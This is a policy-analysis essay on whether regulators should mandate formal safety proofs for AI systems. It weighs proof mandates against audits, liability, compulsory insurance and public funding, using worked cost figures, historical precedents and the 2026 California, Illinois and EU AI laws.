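The proposal compares this system with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it in the United States. The comparison supports demanding evidence before deployment, but not a proof. The FDA accepts evidence from clinical trials and doesn't require companies to prove that a drug is safe for every possible patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a broader requirement. Developers whose systems exceed some threshold of risk or capability would have to provide enough evidence, whether empirical, theoretical or both, to justify high confidence that the systems are safe. Society could then set a maximum yearly rate for accidents of each size. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory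 later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

For the largest risks, this burden could amount to a proof mandate in practice. Suppose a developer had to show that the chance of a disaster was below one in a million a year. To be 95% confident from testing alone, it would need about three million years of operation without a disaster, added up across all its systems. It would have to rely on a theoretical argument instead. Dalrymple and colleagues expect strong guarantees for dangerous systems to need a world model.

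### Other rules a government could choose

A proof mandate is only one way to make a product safer. The table shows four rules a government could apply to the maker of an AI-controlled battery.

| Rule | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Proof mandate | Prove that the battery stays below 50°C in an approved model |
| Outcome rule | Keep fires below one per million batteries a year, by any method |
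| Audit rule | Pay an outsider to check that the company follows its safety procedures |
| Compensation rule | Pay for the damage whenever a battery catches fire |

Under the outcome rule, the maker could use a cheap fuse instead of a proof if the fuse worked as well. Under the audit rule, the maker could pass with poor procedures as long as it followed them exactly. The compensation rule leaves every decision to the maker but takes effect only after someone suffers a loss.

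Some proposals require tests rather than formal proof. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards. He compares this to the regulation of aircraft.

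### When a proof mandate pays

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to mandate a proof for the system in the first worked example, where the expected harm is £10m and the proof costs £1m. If coverage is 0.3, the mandate prevents £3m of harm and society gains £2m per system. If coverage is 0.05, it prevents £0.5m and society loses £0.5m. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm would not buy the proof voluntarily in either case.

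The regulator does not know the coverage but thinks it is 0.3 with probability p, and otherwise 0.05. On average, the mandate pays if

2p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0,

which is true when p is above 20%. A regulator could therefore believe that the proof is probably not worth its cost and still be right to require it, because a good proof would gain society four times what a poor one would lose.

This calculation assumes that firms can find the engineers without giving up anything else. Verification experts are scarce, and a mandate might take them away from testing or monitoring that would have done more good. Suppose the mandate displaces safety work worth a net £1m per system. The gain falls to £1m if coverage is 0.3, and the loss rises to £1.5m if it is 0.05. The mandate now pays only if

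p − 1.5(1 − p) > 0,

so p must be above 60%.

A regulator can do better by choosing which products need proofs. Suppose that 50 drug pumps have proofs with a coverage of 0.3, 50 chatbots have proofs with a coverage of 0.05, and each proof displaces £1m of other safety work. A mandate for all 100 systems would gain £50m on the pumps but lose £75m on the chatbots. A mandate for the pumps alone would gain £50m.

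Research before legislation can also be worth a lot. If p is 30% and the mandate displaces nothing, imposing it immediately gains an average of £0.25m per system. If the regulator first finds out the coverage and imposes the mandate only if it is 0.3, the average gain is £0.6m. The difference is £0.35m per system, so for 1,000 systems the regulator should be willing to spend up to £350m on the research, less the cost of any harm during the delay.

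### Making firms pay for the harm

If firms had to pay for all the harm they caused (s = 1), the regulator would not need to know the coverage, because firms would buy the proof only when it was worthwhile. A firm would buy the £1m proof if coverage was 0.3, which would save it £3m, but not if coverage was 0.05, which would save it only £0.5m. It would also consider what else its engineers could do, because any testing they gave up would have reduced its own losses.

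Liability works only if the firm judges the proof correctly. Even a firm that pays for all the harm may decline a good proof that it underrates or buy a poor one that it overrates. Liability would not correct either mistake, though independent advice might.

Victims must also be able to find out who harmed them and win in court, and the law must recognise their loss. The EU's new directive, for example, excludes claims for purely financial losses. Liability also gives a firm no reason to count the benefit R that its specifications bring to other firms.

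### Disasters that no firm can pay for

Liability works badly for catastrophes because even the largest firms couldn't pay the damages. A company worth £200bn would ignore the 90% of a £2tn loss that it couldn't pay. Money can't compensate people who have died, and after a bad enough disaster there might be no court left to award it. Firms are also likely to misjudge the value of a proof, because they can't learn from catastrophes that have never happened.

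Compulsory insurance could solve part of the problem. Suppose the law makes the start-up in the earlier example, which has a 1% chance of causing £1bn of damage, buy insurance for the first £X. The insurer expects to pay 1% of X. A proof that removes 30% of the risk saves the insurer 0.3% of X, and the start-up gets this as a lower premium. The start-up will therefore buy the £1m proof if

0.003X > £1m,

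which means that X must be above about £333m. If the law required only £100m of cover, the premium would fall by £0.3m and the start-up would decline.

Insurers may not sell that much cover, since many are trying to exclude AI entirely. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but take their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in more capital than insurers have, but the payout may not match the actual losses. Compulsory insurance also doesn't reward a proof unless the insurer can understand it.

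American nuclear law has combined insurance with a limit on liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and they all contribute if an accident costs more than its operator's policy covers. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the law also caps their liability, so operators do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

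When nobody can pay for a disaster or insure against it, a government needs a rule that applies before deployment, but not necessarily a proof mandate. A proof with a coverage of 0.05 removes 5% of the expected harm however large the disaster, and strict tests, limits on access or a ban might remove more.

### Public money for shared tools

Public funding can pay for the tools and specifications that no single firm will buy, such as a £5m model of an electrical grid that would save ten operators £10m in total.

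Funding can also make proofs cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers must pay for thorough testing of each new AI system, whereas good specifications and verification methods would make each later proof cheaper. Suppose such tools cut the cost of a proof from £1m to £0.2m. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm would then buy the proof without a mandate if coverage is 0.3, because its benefit is £0.6m, but would still decline if coverage is 0.05, because its benefit is only £0.1m.

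At the lower price, a mandate would gain either £2.8m or £0.3m per system, before counting what the government spent on the tools. It would therefore pay at either level of coverage if it displaced no better work. If it still displaced £1m of better work, p would have to be above 28% for the mandate to pay, compared with 60% at the old price.

### What earlier rules achieved

In 1987 the American government required federal computers shared by people with different access rights to meet class C2 of the Orange Book, the Defense Department's standard for secure systems, by 1992. The requirement became known as "C2 by 92". Class C2 called for features such as individual logins and a record of who had done what, but not for a proof. The highest class, A1, called for formal verification of a system's design, but no general rule required agencies to buy A1 systems.

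Manufacturers added the C2 features to ordinary products, so the policy improved them. But official evaluations took years. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in 1995, three years after the deadline, and only for a computer not connected to a network. Very few systems reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system intended for A1 but cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales. The government had created demand for C2 features, and manufacturers had little reason to go further.

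The Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s, replaced the Orange Book. It has seven levels of assurance, and only the highest requires formal verification of the whole design. Manufacturers generally stop at the fourth level or below. The level describes how thoroughly an evaluator checked the product's security claims, which can be modest. Windows 2000 reached the fourth level in 2002 under requirements that assumed its users were not hostile, and Microsoft kept fixing serious security flaws in it for years afterward.

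In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that the country's Common Criteria programme lacked performance measures, which made it difficult to show how much the evaluations had improved security. A proof mandate could have the same weakness. If developers chose their own specifications, one could comply by proving a trivial property, such as that its chatbot never writes an answer longer than a million words.

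Aviation regulators allow formal methods but do not require them. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets manufacturers use formal methods in place of some tests and reviews. The manufacturer must justify the method and its assumptions, and must still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus had already used proofs instead of some low-level tests on software for its A380 airliner.

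This kind of credit could attract firms that see little value in more safety, such as the Dodds client who wanted relief from compliance testing. Suppose the £1m proof has a coverage of 0.05, so it saves the firm £0.1m of harm. If it also replaces £0.95m of required tests, the firm gains £0.05m. Society gains £0.45m, provided that the proof catches everything the tests would have caught. It might not, since Fonseca and colleagues built tests that found many bugs that proofs had missed. Credit has not made proofs common either, and Kleppmann notes that engineers still rarely use formal methods for aircraft.

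Voluntary certificates can mislead buyers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not. An independent service that tested the sites for problems such as spam and spyware rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did not have this problem. If regulators let firms advertise their AI as "formally verified" without checking the specification, the label could attract untrustworthy firms in the same way.

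### What the 2026 laws demand

California, Illinois and the European Union have laws on evidence about AI safety. None of the laws in the table requires a formal proof.

| Law | What it demands |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers; the state sets criteria for expert auditors |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and be independent |
| California SB 1119 | Child-safety audits of companion chatbots |
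| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of the largest developers |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, testing and documentation, depending on the system |

In these laws, "verification" can mean an audit without formal proofs. SB 813, which became law in September 2026, creates "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. They can choose their own methods, which might include formal proofs. No developer has to hire one, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law and its earlier versions. If somebody sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

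Earlier versions of the bill gave certification much more weight. One made it a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A full defence could have weakened the incentive to be safe. If a firm's AI were expected to cause £10m of harm and the firm would bear a fifth of it, the firm would pay up to £2m for a certificate to avoid that loss, even if the certificate prevented no harm. It would then have little reason to buy a useful proof.

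From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone carrying out an AI audit covered by the law to register first and to have no interests that would compromise their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the state cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But developers can still avoid an outside audit unless another law requires one. SB 1119 does require one for operators of companion chatbots used by minors (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

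California may go further. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes an order from the governor that asks for recommendations on four measures by 16 November 2026. Under these measures, expert auditors could work inside leading AI companies and check their safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments. The government could verify a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and companies might have to report incidents in which they lose control of a model. Dalrymple and colleagues include remote kill switches among the features that engineers may be able to prove correct even if the group's larger programme fails. A law could therefore require a proof for the switch without requiring one for the model, though the order does not mention proofs.

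Illinois already requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500m that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

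Under these rules, an auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it. In Digital Watch's transcript of the discussion *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said that 12 companies have published such plans, but that they cover different risks and recommend different practices. The Illinois law does require developers to explain how they use the industry's best practices. If proofs became one of those practices, developers would have to address them.

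The EU AI Act is closer to a safety standard. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of it with state laws that make developers assess and disclose risks. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Providers must test these systems and keep technical records, and can judge their own compliance for many of them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, including by trying to make them misbehave. A provider could include a formal proof in its evidence, but the Act does not require one.

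### A mandate to make proofs better

A mandate might improve proofs even if they have low coverage today. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the FDA's rules led drug companies to invest heavily in clinical trials, and that a proof mandate would do the same for AI safety. Developers would have to pay for better tools, and their competitors could not win customers by avoiding that cost. A mandate would also create customers for research results, which a grant cannot guarantee.

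American car makers faced a similar demand in 1970, when Congress required new cars to cut several kinds of pollution by about 90% within a few years. The industry did not yet have a practical way to do this. The government postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and emissions eventually fell to the required levels. Congress had limited emissions and let manufacturers choose the technology. Engineers could measure exhaust emissions, so they knew whether a new device worked. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare AI disaster so easily. This is a reason to consider requiring proofs, but it also means that a mandate could continue for years without anyone knowing whether it was reducing the risk.

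The argument also depends on how much sooner proofs would improve under a mandate. Suppose each system needs a new £1m proof every year, and the mandate raises coverage from 0.05 to 0.3 after five years. For each system, society loses £0.5m a year for five years, or £2.5m in total, then gains £2m a year and recovers its losses in another 15 months. But if coverage would have reached 0.3 after six years without the mandate, the government could have waited and introduced it then. Starting early would bring only one extra year of gains, worth £2m, which is less than the £2.5m lost.

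The mandate must therefore bring the improvement forward by more than 15 months. It might not, because AI companies are already making proofs cheaper for their own reasons. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning team because it expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive without public money. Direct funding could also speed up research for less money. A mandate covering 1,000 systems would lose £500m a year until coverage improved, whereas ARIA's whole programme had £59m.

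A mandate meant to improve proofs would also have to become stricter as the tools got better. Otherwise, developers could keep proving the same easy property, much as computer makers stopped at C2. The regulator would need to choose the properties itself and check that violating them would cause real harm. It could begin with payment limits or drug pumps, where engineers can already write a clear specification. It could add other products when evidence from incidents showed that a proof would have prevented enough of the damage.
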